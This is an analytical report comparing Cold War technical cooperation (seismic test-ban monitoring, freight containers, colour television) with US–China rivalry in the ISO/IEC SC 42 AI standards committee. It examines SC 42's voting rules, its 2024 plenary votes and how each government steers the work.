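Scientists from both blocs first worked together on detecting nuclear tests in the summer of 1958, at a "Conference of Experts" in Geneva. They agreed on a worldwide network of about 180 control posts. Within months, data from American tests suggested that small explosions would be harder to detect than the experts had assumed. Soviet negotiators resisted reopening the agreed report, and the two sides later argued over how many inspections each would allow on its territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the United Kingdom also negotiated, did not cover underground tests. Richards and Zavales argue in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that all the most important technical issues had become apparent by then.

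The second attempt began with a smaller task. Sweden proposed a group to study the technical side of verification, and on 22 July 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly, set up the Group of Scientific Experts. According to *The GSE Story*, Rodolfo Console's lecture on the group's history, the experts had to specify an international monitoring system made up of a global network of seismological stations, fast links for exchanging their data, and centres to process it. The group's mandate did not cover how certain a government needed to be before signing a treaty.

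Politics still affected the wording. The Soviet delegation was satisfied with a passage on data centres once it described them as government-authorised and under the complete control of the host state. The draft listed several possible systems at the United States' suggestion, and the Americans favoured keeping the list in the final report to avoid committing themselves. Neutral Sweden and Bulgaria, a Soviet ally, both wanted a firm recommendation, while the Soviet Union wanted more than one international centre. Bulgaria's agreement with Sweden is a single instance and does not prove much, but it would have been unlikely under strict bloc discipline.

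Over the next two decades the experts built the system in trials. They separated Level I data, short measurements such as the arrival time and strength of a wave, from Level II data, the full recordings, which are much larger. In a technical test in 1984 they exchanged Level I data over the telecommunication system of the World Meteorological Organization, which weather services in both blocs already used. The group told the Conference on Disarmament, as the Geneva forum was by then called, that its practical tests had yielded "extremely valuable experience" and new technical information. A second trial followed in 1991, and a third began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995. The weather network is a small example of what functionalists hope for, in that a routine service became part of a security arrangement, but this happened because governments had already asked for the arrangement.

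Under the mandate for negotiating a complete test ban, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, negotiators were to take the group's work into account. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, less than three years after talks began. Its International Monitoring System sends seismic, radionuclide and other data to an international centre (Peace and Health Blog, 2026). The group's work probably shortened the talks, because the seismic part of that system already had a tested design. The political will for a treaty came with the end of the Cold War rather than from the group, which had by then been meeting for well over a decade. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

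### Export controls and the Eastern bloc's own standards

The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries even while working with them on standards committees. They coordinated these restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from 1950 to 1994. Without a treaty, its member governments met in Paris, agreed unanimously on lists of arms, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, including advanced computers and machine tools, and enforced the lists under their own laws. After China entered the Korean War, the allies limited exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union until 1957.

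CoCom governed what companies could sell, but published standards were available to anyone. A Soviet engineer could therefore help draft a standard for a machine that no Western company could sell him. In the most famous breach of the controls, in the 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company supplied milling equipment and control systems that Soviet yards could use to make quieter submarine propellers. The controls were meant to prevent this kind of military use. Neither the rules nor the breach involved a standards committee.

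The Eastern bloc also had its own standards system. The Soviet Union's state standards, called GOST, were legally binding on its factories and carried a warning to that effect. The Council for Mutual Economic Assistance (Comecon), the bloc's trade organisation, issued common standards that its members agreed to apply in a 1974 convention. Soviet factories therefore had to follow rules from Moscow or Comecon, whatever Soviet delegates had agreed to in Geneva. Some of these rules followed ISO texts, but where they did not, even a unanimous ISO vote changed little in the factories.

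Early standardizers had hoped for more. Yates told MIT News that some of them thought their work would create world peace.

### What separated the three cases

| | Freight container | Colour television | Seismic monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sent the delegates | National standards bodies | Governments, through the ITU | Governments, through the disarmament forum |
| What governments had asked for | Nothing in particular | In the French and Soviet case, support for a system already chosen | A design for a monitoring system |
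| What a side could lose | The cost of changing sizes | Licence income and prestige | Some secrecy about its nuclear tests |
| Result | One standard that both blocs used | Two systems in Europe | A tested design, which the treaty of 1996 drew on |

A mandate from a political body mattered most in the seismic case, because states owned the stations and data centres, and no Soviet seismologist could have sent their readings abroad on his own authority. The container engineers needed no mandate because no government's security depended on the length of a container. In television, governments had in effect decided some delegates' positions beforehand, which left them little to discuss.

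A mandate is not enough. The 1958 experts had one and reached agreement, but their governments were negotiating a treaty at the same time, so every revision of the science looked like a move in the negotiation. The 1976 group had a narrower question and more time, and its trials produced results that negotiators could inspect. The effect of the mandate cannot be separated from that of the stakes, because the three cases differ in both. Governments may let experts work freely only where they already want an answer.

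### Where the comparison with China and AI is weak

American trade with the Soviet Union came to a few billion dollars even in good years, while American trade with China runs to hundreds of billions. American and Chinese companies therefore have more to gain from common standards than American and Soviet companies ever did. Yates, speaking during the first US–China trade war, said that international standards could support economic integration "in spite of tariffs". But with more trade, each clause of a standard can also affect more sales, and the television case shows what governments may do when they expect a standard to favour their own industry.

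Soviet delegates came from state bodies, whereas Chinese delegates in SC 42 often come from companies with customers abroad and commercial interests of their own. This could make delegates more independent of their government, if the government allows it. The container companies sent executives who could redesign a part and commit their firms to it, but Yates says that businesses now nominate more junior staff, who are less likely to feel authorized to compromise.

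Standards bodies may also work too slowly for AI. Sturen told ISO's council in 1978 of the "shocking fact" that an international standard took seven years on average. The delay was tolerable for shipping containers, because their dimensions were still useful when the text was ready, and seismologists could spend two decades on their system because earthquakes do not change. AI developers replace their models within months, so a test method may be out of date by the time members vote on it.

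The last difference matters most for catastrophic risk. Seismic waves cross borders, so a government could check a rival's statement against instruments on its own soil. The experts' system made this check better and cheaper, but governments could have done some of it without the experts. An AI model being tested in a company's data centre sends out no such signal, so a rival would have to rely on what the company or its government chose to disclose.

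## How a proposal becomes a standard in SC 42 and who can stop it

An American or Chinese delegation can oppose a planned AI standard at several points between the first proposal and publication. Under SC 42's rules, it is hard for one or two countries to block a standard in a ballot. They have a better chance in the working groups, where experts can hold a proposal back before any country votes.

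Most of the rules are in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives. ISO (2026) announced that a new edition would take effect on 5 October 2026 and replace the separate supplements of ISO, the IEC and JTC 1. The two plenaries examined below met in 2024, under the earlier rules, but none of the 20 main changes that ISO lists concerns the voting thresholds.

### The stages

| Stage | Text | What it takes to move on |
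|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | A formal proposal within 24 months |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Approval by two thirds of the P-members voting, and experts from at least five of them |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus among national bodies after they comment |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard | Approval by two thirds of the P-members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
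| Approval | Final draft | The same as at the enquiry stage |
| Publication | International standard | Periodic review |

An idea that is not ready for a vote can start as a preliminary work item. The committee only has to agree to register it, and registration does not commit anyone to a standard.

The first real test is the vote on a new work item proposal. A national body can submit one, as can another committee or an outside organisation with the highest grade of liaison. The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies at least an outline. P-members then vote by correspondence, usually over twelve weeks. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without a written reason, although the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether a reason is good. If a proposal wins the vote but too few countries offer experts, the proposer can ask for four more weeks to find them.

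Experts in a working group then write the working draft. If they want to widen its scope, two thirds of the P-members voting have to agree. The committee draft then goes to all national bodies for eight to sixteen weeks of comments, and the chair judges whether the national bodies are close enough to consensus to continue. The chair can also skip the committee draft, in cooperation with the secretariat and the project leader or convenor (the head of the working group). In SC 42 the chair and the secretariat are American, but the suggestion to skip should come from the convenor or project leader, after the experts confirm that they agree.

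National bodies first vote on a draft's content at the enquiry stage. A technical specification skips that stage, so after the same vote any project needs to start, two thirds of the P-members voting can approve it for publication.

Committees currently have to review each published international standard at least every five years and confirm, revise or withdraw it. From May 2027, each standard will instead have a "stability date", and committees will have to plan their own reviews around it. SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, comes up for review that same year.

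A project must also reach the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an international standard. The central office of ISO or the IEC cancels any project that misses this limit or has not reached the enquiry stage six months before it.

### How many votes it takes to block a text

If 30 national bodies, all P-members, vote on a draft international standard and 8 vote against it, the draft fails. The 22 votes in favour (73 per cent) exceed the required two thirds, but the 8 against (27 per cent) exceed the limit of one quarter. With 7 against (23 per cent), it would pass.

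When only P-members vote, the limit on negative votes is always the harder test. The two-thirds test matters only when observers vote too. If P-members split 15 to 9 and 14 observers all vote in favour, 24 per cent of the votes are negative, which is within the limit, but the draft fails because only 62.5 per cent of P-members support it.

The example is close to SC 42's real turnout. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) gives the results of two ballots in which 40 national bodies took part and 11 abstained, leaving 29 votes that counted in each. If the same 29 voted on a draft international standard, the United States or China would need seven partners to block it. No proposal at the two plenaries examined below drew more than four objections.

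Stopping a project at the start takes more votes than defeating the finished draft. With 29 votes cast, ten countries would have to oppose a new proposal, since 19 in favour is just short of the two thirds needed. A group of eight or nine could therefore lose that vote and still defeat the draft two or three years later. The same group could not block a technical specification, so supporters of a contested text have a reason to publish it in that form.

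Abstentions do not count against a proposal. One of Filip's two ballots asked whether to launch a proposal on managing the risks of generative AI, probably the forerunner of ISO/IEC TS 25568, a Chinese-led project. It passed by 23 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Filip counted this as 79.3 per cent support, but the figure would have been 57.5 per cent if abstentions had counted. The Directives encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack a national consensus or expert input, so a large number of abstentions may only mean that few countries are interested in the subject.

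A country that loses a vote can appeal, and the management boards of ISO and the IEC consider appeals at every stage from the proposal to the final draft. If a draft fails, the committee may revise it and hold another ballot.

Projects can also stall without any vote. Filip reported that a project on the robustness of neural networks had lost two meetings because nobody had sent contributions. A specification on explaining the decisions of AI systems had "strong consensus" after national comments but needed a nine-month extension while its editors worked the comments into the text. Under the 36-month limit, a determined minority could in principle use up a project's time by disputing its wording. Projects that nobody opposes can also run out of time if too few experts are available to work on them.

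### One contested project

In October 2024 Working Group 2, SC 42's group on data, recommended a vote on a new standard called the machine learning model description framework. The standard would set out what documentation a model should have so that organisations that develop, supply or use it can manage it throughout its life. The nominated editor was Wanzhong Ma of China, who had already edited SC 42's technical report on computational approaches to AI.

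At the plenary in Versailles that month, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed in Resolution 351 to launch a twelve-week ballot on the proposal. The United States and the United Kingdom objected. Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, South Korea, Luxembourg and Sweden abstained.

The objections did not stop the ballot. Even if the plenary had refused, China's national body could have submitted the proposal itself. ISO/IEC opened the vote on 20 November 2024 and registered the project as ISO/IEC 25623 on 29 April 2025. Registration means that at least two thirds of voting P-members approved the proposal and at least five promised to provide experts. It does not show whether the United States voted against it or had changed its mind.

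The two objectors could have defeated the generative AI proposal alone only if three or fewer countries had voted for it. Even if all seven abstaining countries had joined them, the proposal would have needed 18 votes in favour, and it received 23.

The drafting has been slower. At the end of May 2026 the project was still at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, although ISO/IEC notes that a working group has prepared a draft. General opposition to Chinese texts is unlikely to be the cause, since ISO/IEC published another Chinese-led document in June 2026, a technical specification on making model training more efficient (ISO/IEC, 2026).

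### The votes in Seoul and Versailles

Of the 34 resolutions from Versailles, numbered 344 to 377, nine drew at least one objection, four drew only abstentions, and 21 were unanimous. At the previous plenary, in Seoul in April 2024, only one of 34 resolutions drew an objection and none drew an abstention (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

These totals overstate agreement in SC 42, because many of the resolutions were routine ones that set up liaisons with other committees, moved target dates or reappointed editors. Disagreement is more likely over new projects. At the two meetings, SC 42 agreed to launch ballots on ten new projects, and six drew objections.

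| Meeting | Proposed project | Editor from | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Measuring performance on classification and similar tasks | China and United States | None | 0 |
| Seoul | Lightweight AI systems | South Korea | United States | 0 |
| Seoul | Healthcare terminology | OECD | None | 0 |
| Seoul | Measuring uncertainty in AI systems | Germany | None | 0 |
| Versailles | Model description framework | China | United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
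| Versailles | Removing personal identifiers from training data | India | United States | 1 |
| Versailles | Reliability assessment | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | 3 |
| Versailles | Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | 2 |
| Versailles | Human-machine teaming | Japan | None | 1 |
| Versailles | Quality of generative AI output data | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | 4 |

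The United States objected to five of the ten, one with a Chinese editor, three with Indian editors and one with a South Korean editor. Rivalry with China could explain at most one of these objections. Every delegation at the Seoul plenary had accepted two of the Indian-led projects, on reliability and training data, as preliminary items with the same editors. Six months later the United States opposed turning them into full projects. It may have thought the ideas were not ready, or that SC 42 was starting too much work, but the resolutions don't record its reasons.

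SC 42 itself sometimes opposes new work for similar reasons. In Seoul it unanimously advised JTC 1 against another subcommittee's proposal on testing machine-learning systems, because the text would overlap with one already under way.

US partners do not seem to act as a bloc either. The United Kingdom joined the American objection to the Chinese-led project, but Australia only abstained, although it had sided with the United States against two of the Indian-led ones. Canada, Germany and Japan neither objected nor abstained. The Americans also did not refuse to work with Chinese editors. In Seoul, SC 42 unanimously backed Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as joint editors of the project on measuring performance. By December 2025 the project had been approved, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), which lists it among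 those led by Chinese experts.

Some evidence points the other way. The model description framework drew more abstentions than any other proposal, and France, South Korea and Sweden abstained on nothing else in Versailles. Some delegations may have been wary of a Chinese proposal without wanting to oppose it openly. They may equally have disliked the project itself, since SC 42 was already finishing a standard on what information to disclose about AI systems. Brazil's abstention is weaker evidence, because Brazil abstained on all six new projects in Versailles.

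The records show no Chinese objection or abstention at either meeting. Chinese delegates may have been content with every decision, or they may have raised their objections earlier and in private. The resolutions do not list who was present, so readers cannot tell whether a country agreed or its delegates were out of the room.

Both meetings also took place in 2024, so they are not evidence of how either government's delegates have voted since. Two plenaries are too small a sample to rule out a modest political effect, but they count against the idea that the United States routinely opposes Chinese proposals.

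### What happens before a vote

Working groups filter out many proposals before a plenary sees them. In Versailles, Working Group 3, which deals with trustworthiness, planned to recommend five new projects for a ballot. By the end of the week Filip had marked three as needing more work, including one on watermarking AI-generated content so that others can recognise it. The resolutions reflect the watermarking proposal only in a new liaison with ISO's committee on graphical symbols. The two proposals that went forward, on reliability and on documenting ethical implications, both drew objections.

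Working groups also settle wording that a plenary may never discuss. One of the group's projects covers AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices. Its original scope included processes for self-assessment and third-party audits, which the group deleted because ISO's rules require standards to stay neutral about who checks compliance. A company that wanted to avoid outside audits would have welcomed the deletion, though a regulator might have regretted it. The resolution on this project records only a longer timetable and a British abstention.

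A dispute between American and Chinese experts would probably also happen at this level, over the wording of a draft, and the resolutions would not show it.

### Who runs the groups

The people who lead working groups have more influence than their formal powers suggest. Convenors run the discussions and take the group's recommendations to the plenary. Project leaders manage the drafting and usually come from the country that proposed the project. Project leaders and editors must act "in a purely international capacity", and convenors have no vote of their own in ballots of national bodies. But whoever writes the first draft can shape the standard, because other experts then spend months responding to it.

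The table below shows the posts in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's latest public list of officers, dated November 2024. It includes the changes that the Versailles plenary approved for 2025 to 2027.

| Post | Country of the holder |
|---|---|
| Chair and committee manager | United States |
| Working Group 1, foundational standards | Ireland (Canada until the end of 2024) |
| Working Group 2, data | China by December 2025 (United States in November 2024) |
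| Working Group 3, trustworthiness | Ireland |
| Working Group 4, use cases and applications | Japan |
| Working Group 5, computational approaches | China |
| Joint group on testing | United Kingdom |
| Joint group on health | Japan |
| Joint group on functional safety | Italy |
| Joint group on natural language | France and South Africa |
| Joint group on conformity assessment | Switzerland and Australia |

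The sources conflict on who leads Working Group 2. The committee's list names David Boyd of the United States as convenor, and the Versailles plenary thanked him in that role. SESEC, reporting on a December 2025 meeting of the Chinese mirror committee, says a Chinese expert holds the post but doesn't name the person. Both can be right if the post changed hands in between. The committee's list is older, and it still shows the convenors of Working Groups 1 and 4 whom SC 42 had already agreed to replace. China therefore probably leads two of the five working groups and the United States none, although the United States keeps the chair and the secretariat.

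Neither country could have taken such a post by itself. Under the current rule, reproduced in Japanese guidance on the new Directives (JISC/JSA, 2026), the committee manager calls for candidates for at least six weeks when a convenor's term ends. If more than one person stands, or if the committee rejects the only candidate, the national bodies vote and the candidate with the most votes wins. ISO also now encourages secretariats to consider chairs from other countries, so ANSI could propose a non-American to succeed Diab.

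Editorships are spread more widely. In Versailles, SC 42 unanimously renewed 27 editing posts. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, and South Korea had three. China, the United States, Canada and India had two each, and four other countries had one each. Stephen Kwan held both American posts. Xiaoqi Cao, one of the Chinese editors, was responsible for a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, which was published in 2024, about three years after the 2021 decision to ballot it.

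DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute's entry for the project, places ISO/IEC 25623 in Working Group 2. A Chinese editor is preparing the text there and, if SESEC is right, the group's convenor is now Chinese too. If the 36 months run from the project's registration, the draft must reach the enquiry stage by the end of October 2027 unless the project gets an extension. The United States and the United Kingdom could then vote against it again, but at SC 42's recent turnout they would need six more countries to block it.

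## How governments steer standards work

National bodies cast the votes in SC 42, but governments can influence what those bodies propose, which experts attend and who pays for the work. China does this openly, with published targets and a state institute that runs its committees. The United States leaves most of the work to private organisations, although the White House has treated standards as part of its competition with China since at least 2023.

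### What a state gains from a standard

The most direct gain from shaping a standard is market access. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, governments are supposed to base their product rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A company whose products already follow the international standard can sell them abroad without redesigning them, while a competitor with a different design has to pay for the changes.

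A standard can also bring in royalties. If following it requires a patented invention, the patent's owner can charge everyone who follows it. For a $200 phone that sells 50 million units a year, a 1 per cent royalty brings in $100 million a year. The owner also has products ready while competitors are still adapting theirs, as Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) point out in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*.

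Once a country has bought equipment built to one standard, changing to another is expensive. Chinese companies that offer funded railway projects abroad often require Chinese standards, so the buyer may have to rely on Chinese companies for maintenance. Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases of such lock-in apart from a handful of railways, although analysts have warned that China uses its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to lock in whole countries. Chinese standards experts said that the many agreements on mutual recognition of standards had "no substance".

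Finally, governments gain influence over norms. For example, a standard for surveillance cameras might list the facial features that a system should record, and buyers may then treat recording them as normal.

SC 42's standards on vocabulary and management routines contain few inventions worth patenting, so royalties probably matter much less than in mobile telephony. Market access matters more, because if customers start asking for evidence that a supplier follows ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, the suppliers that already work that way will have the least to change.

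### China: published targets and a coordinating institute

China's State Council, in its *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), named AI, quantum information and biotechnology as priorities for standards research. Companies were to lead international standards work with guidance from the government, under the overall leadership of the Communist Party. Provinces were to include standards work when they evaluated officials' performance, and organisations could win rewards for important standards. Officials therefore have a reason to produce many standards and to report how many they produce.

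The State Council also wanted China to convert more than 85 per cent of international standards into domestic ones by 2025. Sheehan and Feldgoise thought 85 per cent unrealistic for the foreseeable future, but they described the goal as alignment between domestic and international standards, which may be a stricter measure. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) later put the conversion rate at 88.9 per cent by the end of 2025, according to The Star's *China's international standards conversion at 88.9%* (2026). The rate does not measure how much Chinese committees changed the texts they converted.

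China's main plan for AI standards is the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which MIIT, the industry ministry, issued with the internet regulator, the state planning commission and SAC. Its targets for 2026 were more than 50 new national and industry standards, more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards, and participation in writing at least 20 international standards. The last target is modest, because a country can take part by sending one expert to the working group.

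CESI, the industry ministry's research institute, connects these plans to the committees. It runs the secretariats of SAC/SC 42 and the cybersecurity committee TC260, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). After the JTC 1 plenary in Chengdu in November 2025, SESEC relayed an account that the Chinese delegation had "successfully fulfilled all its participation tasks", which implies that somebody had set those tasks beforehand.

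The results it listed were ordinary committee business. Chinese experts won or kept several posts, and JTC 1 decided to publish two reports they had led and approved the revision of a smart-city standard. Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, which has a Chinese chair. The subcommittee asked a small group to clarify it.

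On 8 April 2026 CESI held a symposium in Beijing on international AI standards. More than 30 senior standards staff and experts came from research institutes and companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi, iFlytek, SenseTime and ZTE. Officials from MIIT, SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce also attended, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). A state research academy reported on the ITU, Huawei on SC 42, and Alibaba on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose engineers write the internet's basic protocols. CESI presented the national strategy.

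At the symposium, companies and ministries shared information on work across three international organisations. The problems on the agenda included poor coordination between industry and standards work, and the difficulty Chinese companies had adapting to foreign rules when they expanded abroad. The participants concluded that standards had become critical for entering overseas markets, which gives them a commercial reason to want standards that foreigners will accept. SESEC does not mention any instruction on how to vote.

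### The United States: private leadership with a security exception

ANSI, the private body that holds the American seat in ISO, accredits many specialised standards developers. The government takes part mainly through NIST, which coordinates the agencies and sends experts. Federal policy requires agencies to use private consensus standards unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The government's role has grown, as Kerry (2024) describes in *Small Yards, Big Tents*, a Brookings Institution report on cooperation over standards. In 2012 a White House memorandum allowed agencies to convene or actively engage in standards work in areas of national priority, and a 2016 revision of federal policy strengthened coordination among agencies.

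In May 2023 the Biden administration published a national strategy for standards in critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It proposed more money for research that precedes standards, more American participants in international bodies, training, and closer work with partner countries. It also described the federal government as "uniquely suited to lead standards development on topics of national security". Cameron Kerry, a former acting secretary of commerce, warned that a broad reading of "national security" could erode the private standards system. He wanted the government to state its own needs, for example in defence purchasing, and let standards committees decide how to meet them.

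The United States has not always backed its ambitions for standards work with money. When Kerry wrote, Congress had not yet funded a pilot programme of grants to help people take part. The Chinese government, by contrast, pays companies for each proposal they submit to an international body, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise. This has produced many weak proposals, which committees usually reject quickly but still have to read. China also pays for technical staff to prepare good drafts, which probably gives it more influence.

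The Trump administration was blunter about rivalry. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) includes a heading on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and calls for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a Washington think tank's annotated edition of the plan, reproduces its opening claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". This is a different route to influence from committee work, because if most developers build on American chips and models, American designs become the standard in practice, whatever ISO publishes.

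The AI Action Plan also objected that some international bodies favoured burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, read the plan as a call for strong American participation because China might otherwise fill the gap, but found it unclear whether the administration would propose new standards. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* welcomed the plan's aim of countering China in governance bodies but called its tone towards partner countries somewhat antagonistic.

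In Shanghai, days after the American plan appeared, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, announced a 13-point plan for global AI governance. It supports dialogue among national standards bodies and the use of the ITU, ISO and IEC, with particular attention to developing countries. China also proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

Since then, the American government appears to have competed inside the committees rather than leaving them or shutting China out. When President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations in January 2026, the ITU was not among them. A NIST official spoke at the event held alongside SC 42's Singapore plenary in April, and in May an ANSI employee was still the committee manager of ISO/IEC JTC 1. NIST is also running a pilot to prepare early drafts of AI standards for private bodies to take up. None of this shows how American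 delegates now vote on Chinese proposals.

### How many AI standards China leads

Sun Wei of SAMR told a press conference on 24 November 2026 that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 were general, covering subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction and trustworthiness. The other 49 were for sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 15 technical bodies had worked on them (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026).

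The total is much larger than the SC 42 count. In December 2025 SESEC listed 11 SC 42 documents led by Chinese experts, 6 published and 5 under way. Only two of the six published documents are full international standards, one on data quality and one on the architecture of systems that organise knowledge. Two are technical specifications and two are technical reports. One of the five unfinished projects, which has an American co-editor, is a new edition of one of those specifications.

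| Figure | Source and date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 78 | SAMR, November 2026 | International AI standards whose development China led. SAMR's figures do not separate published texts from drafts or name the organisations |
| 11 | SESEC, December 2025 | SC 42 only: 6 published documents of three ranks, and 5 projects |
| 285 | SAMR, for 2025 | International standards in all fields that China led and released |
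| Nearly 200 | MIIT, August 2026 | "Key standards" for China's AI sector |

The last figure comes from Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). MIIT gave it as a measure of how the ministry steers the domestic industry, so it should not be added to or compared with the 78.

The counts of 78 and 11 could both be right. SAMR's 78 covers more organisations and came almost a year later. Standards for smart cities or manufacturing would normally belong to other committees, and the ITU, where Chinese companies submit many proposals, also publishes on AI. But the 78 is not evidence that China dominates, because SAMR gave no total for all countries.

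China probably leads more of SC 42's work than the average member does, as one would expect from a country with a large AI industry, but far from most of it. In March 2024, Kerry counted 17 published SC 42 standards and reports and 27 in progress. The 11 Chinese-led documents would make up a quarter of those 44, and the true share is probably lower because SC 42 has since started more projects. More than 100 of the committee's more than 800 experts, or roughly one in eight, come from SAC/SC 42.

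Across all fields, the figures also show a growing Chinese role but not Chinese control. In 2021 China took part in 668 ISO committees and subcommittees, up from 465 in 2005 and the third-highest number after the United Kingdom and Germany. It ranked sixth in secretariats, with 69, slightly fewer than in 2016. Growth has continued since, with the 285 standards of 2025 up 26.7 per cent on the year before and China's 505 new proposals up 15.8 per cent.

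The number of proposals a country submits is a poor measure of its influence, because 50 weak ones may change nothing. ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) argues that American security officials misused NIST data on participation by treating more Chinese submissions as proof of more influence. It also argues that analysts look at such data partly because submissions are easy to count.

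### Surveillance cameras, a new internet protocol and bloc votes

The best-known complaints about Chinese steering concern the ITU, where governments represent their countries. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. ITU standards are voluntary, but governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy because many lack the staff to write their own. A standard that treated police face-matching as routine could therefore influence countries that had never debated the practice, and the proposing companies' cameras would already comply with it.

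In 2019 Huawei, two Chinese telephone companies and MIIT asked the ITU to begin work on "New IP". The existing Internet Protocol tries to deliver each packet of data to its address but doesn't guarantee when it will arrive. Huawei's engineers argued that future uses such as holographic calls would need guaranteed delivery times, so the network would have to know more about each packet. Critics feared that this would also make it easier for operators, many of them state-owned, to identify users and cut them off. Western governments and internet engineers added that the subject belonged in the IETF. The ITU's members did not agree to start the work.

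New IP attracted opponents from many countries and failed, while the surveillance proposals went through specialist groups that few Western companies attended. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that many companies have stopped taking part in the ITU's standards work because they consider its procedures weak and its decisions too political. Their absence makes it easier for proposals to pass, but more of the industry will ignore the resulting standards.

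Weak procedures at the ITU can also help a government protect its home market. China could turn a domestic standard into an ITU standard, make it mandatory at home, and tell trading partners that it was following an international standard, as trade rules require.

Claims of bloc voting mostly concern telecommunications. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported two meetings at which Chinese participants were told to vote for a Huawei proposal. Sheehan and Feldgoise call such instructions a blatant violation of the rules. An earlier dispute involved public opinion more than orders. In 2016 the companies in 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, had to choose a method of correcting transmission errors in 5G. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, first backed the method that the American company Qualcomm supported for data, then sided with Huawei. In 2018, when Chinese internet users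 heard about Lenovo's first vote, many accused the company of betraying the country, and its founder publicly defended it.

Lenovo's change of side is close to what one would expect from rivalry between states, but 3GPP still agreed to use Qualcomm's preferred method for data and Huawei's for control signals.

### How often steering changes the result

To gauge how common manipulation was, Sheehan and Feldgoise read 15 submissions that American private organisations, mostly industry associations, had sent to NIST in answer to its questions about Chinese participation. One described an instance of undue influence, two more said that the problem existed, and the other 12 did not report any. American standards professionals told them privately that Chinese participants usually followed the rules. Kerry heard much the same in his interviews and cites a telecommunications advisory committee to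 the US government that found "no empirical evidence" that any government had comprehensively captured the process.

This evidence has limits. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that companies with business in China may not want to accuse it in a public document. People who spend their careers in standards committees also have an interest in describing them as sound. Neither study covers the period since the American plan of 2025, and both call for continued attention to Chinese conduct.

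Commentators who see standards as a new area of rivalry rely more on stated intentions. *Is China Stacking the Technology Deck by Setting International Standards* (The Diplomat, 2021) describes a state-directed strategy to gain a structural advantage over the West. These commentators can cite official documents from both sides, since the State Council's outline links standards to national competitiveness and the White House plan names China as the party to counter. Governments that expect rivalry may also cause it by treating each proposal from the other side as a manoeuvre.

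Governments were steering standards long before China was a serious competitor. France and the Soviet Union agreed on a colour television standard before the engineers met, and it ended badly. Soviet-bloc and Western delegates still managed to agree on a standard freight container in the same decade.

The effect of government steering depends mostly on whether it shapes the drafts or dictates the votes. A government that pays for good drafts and sends well-prepared engineers changes what a committee discusses, but other members can still improve or reject the text. If it tells delegates how to vote regardless of the text, discussion cannot affect their votes. Most of the documented steering in SC 42, by both China and the United States, is of the first kind, and the committee has kept approving work led by each country. The few documented cases of voting under instruction come from telecommunications,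 where patents and equipment sales put far more money at stake. If AI standards begin to decide who can sell a product, the same pressure could reach SC 42.

### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, other governments reduced its role in international telecommunications bodies. In March 2022 CEPT, through which European governments coordinate telecommunications and radio frequencies, suspended Russia and Belarus. Russia remained a member of the ITU, but that autumn the members elected the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin as secretary-general over Rashid Ismailov of Russia, by 139 votes to 25, and did not elect Russia to the ITU's governing council.

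JTC 1 kept Russia as a P-member, and Russian delegates attended the Chengdu plenary alongside American, Chinese and British delegates. JTC 1 and CEPT probably acted differently partly because of their memberships. Nearly all of CEPT's remaining members opposed the invasion, whereas ISO and the IEC include China, India and many other countries that did not join the sanctions. National standards bodies, some of them private, also face less pressure than ministries to make a diplomatic statement. Since Russia kept its place in JTC 1 after the invasion, China and the United States are unlikely to lose theirs over a trade dispute. The Russian case provides little evidence about whether engineers from hostile countries can still draft a difficult text together.

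### Europe's contacts with China

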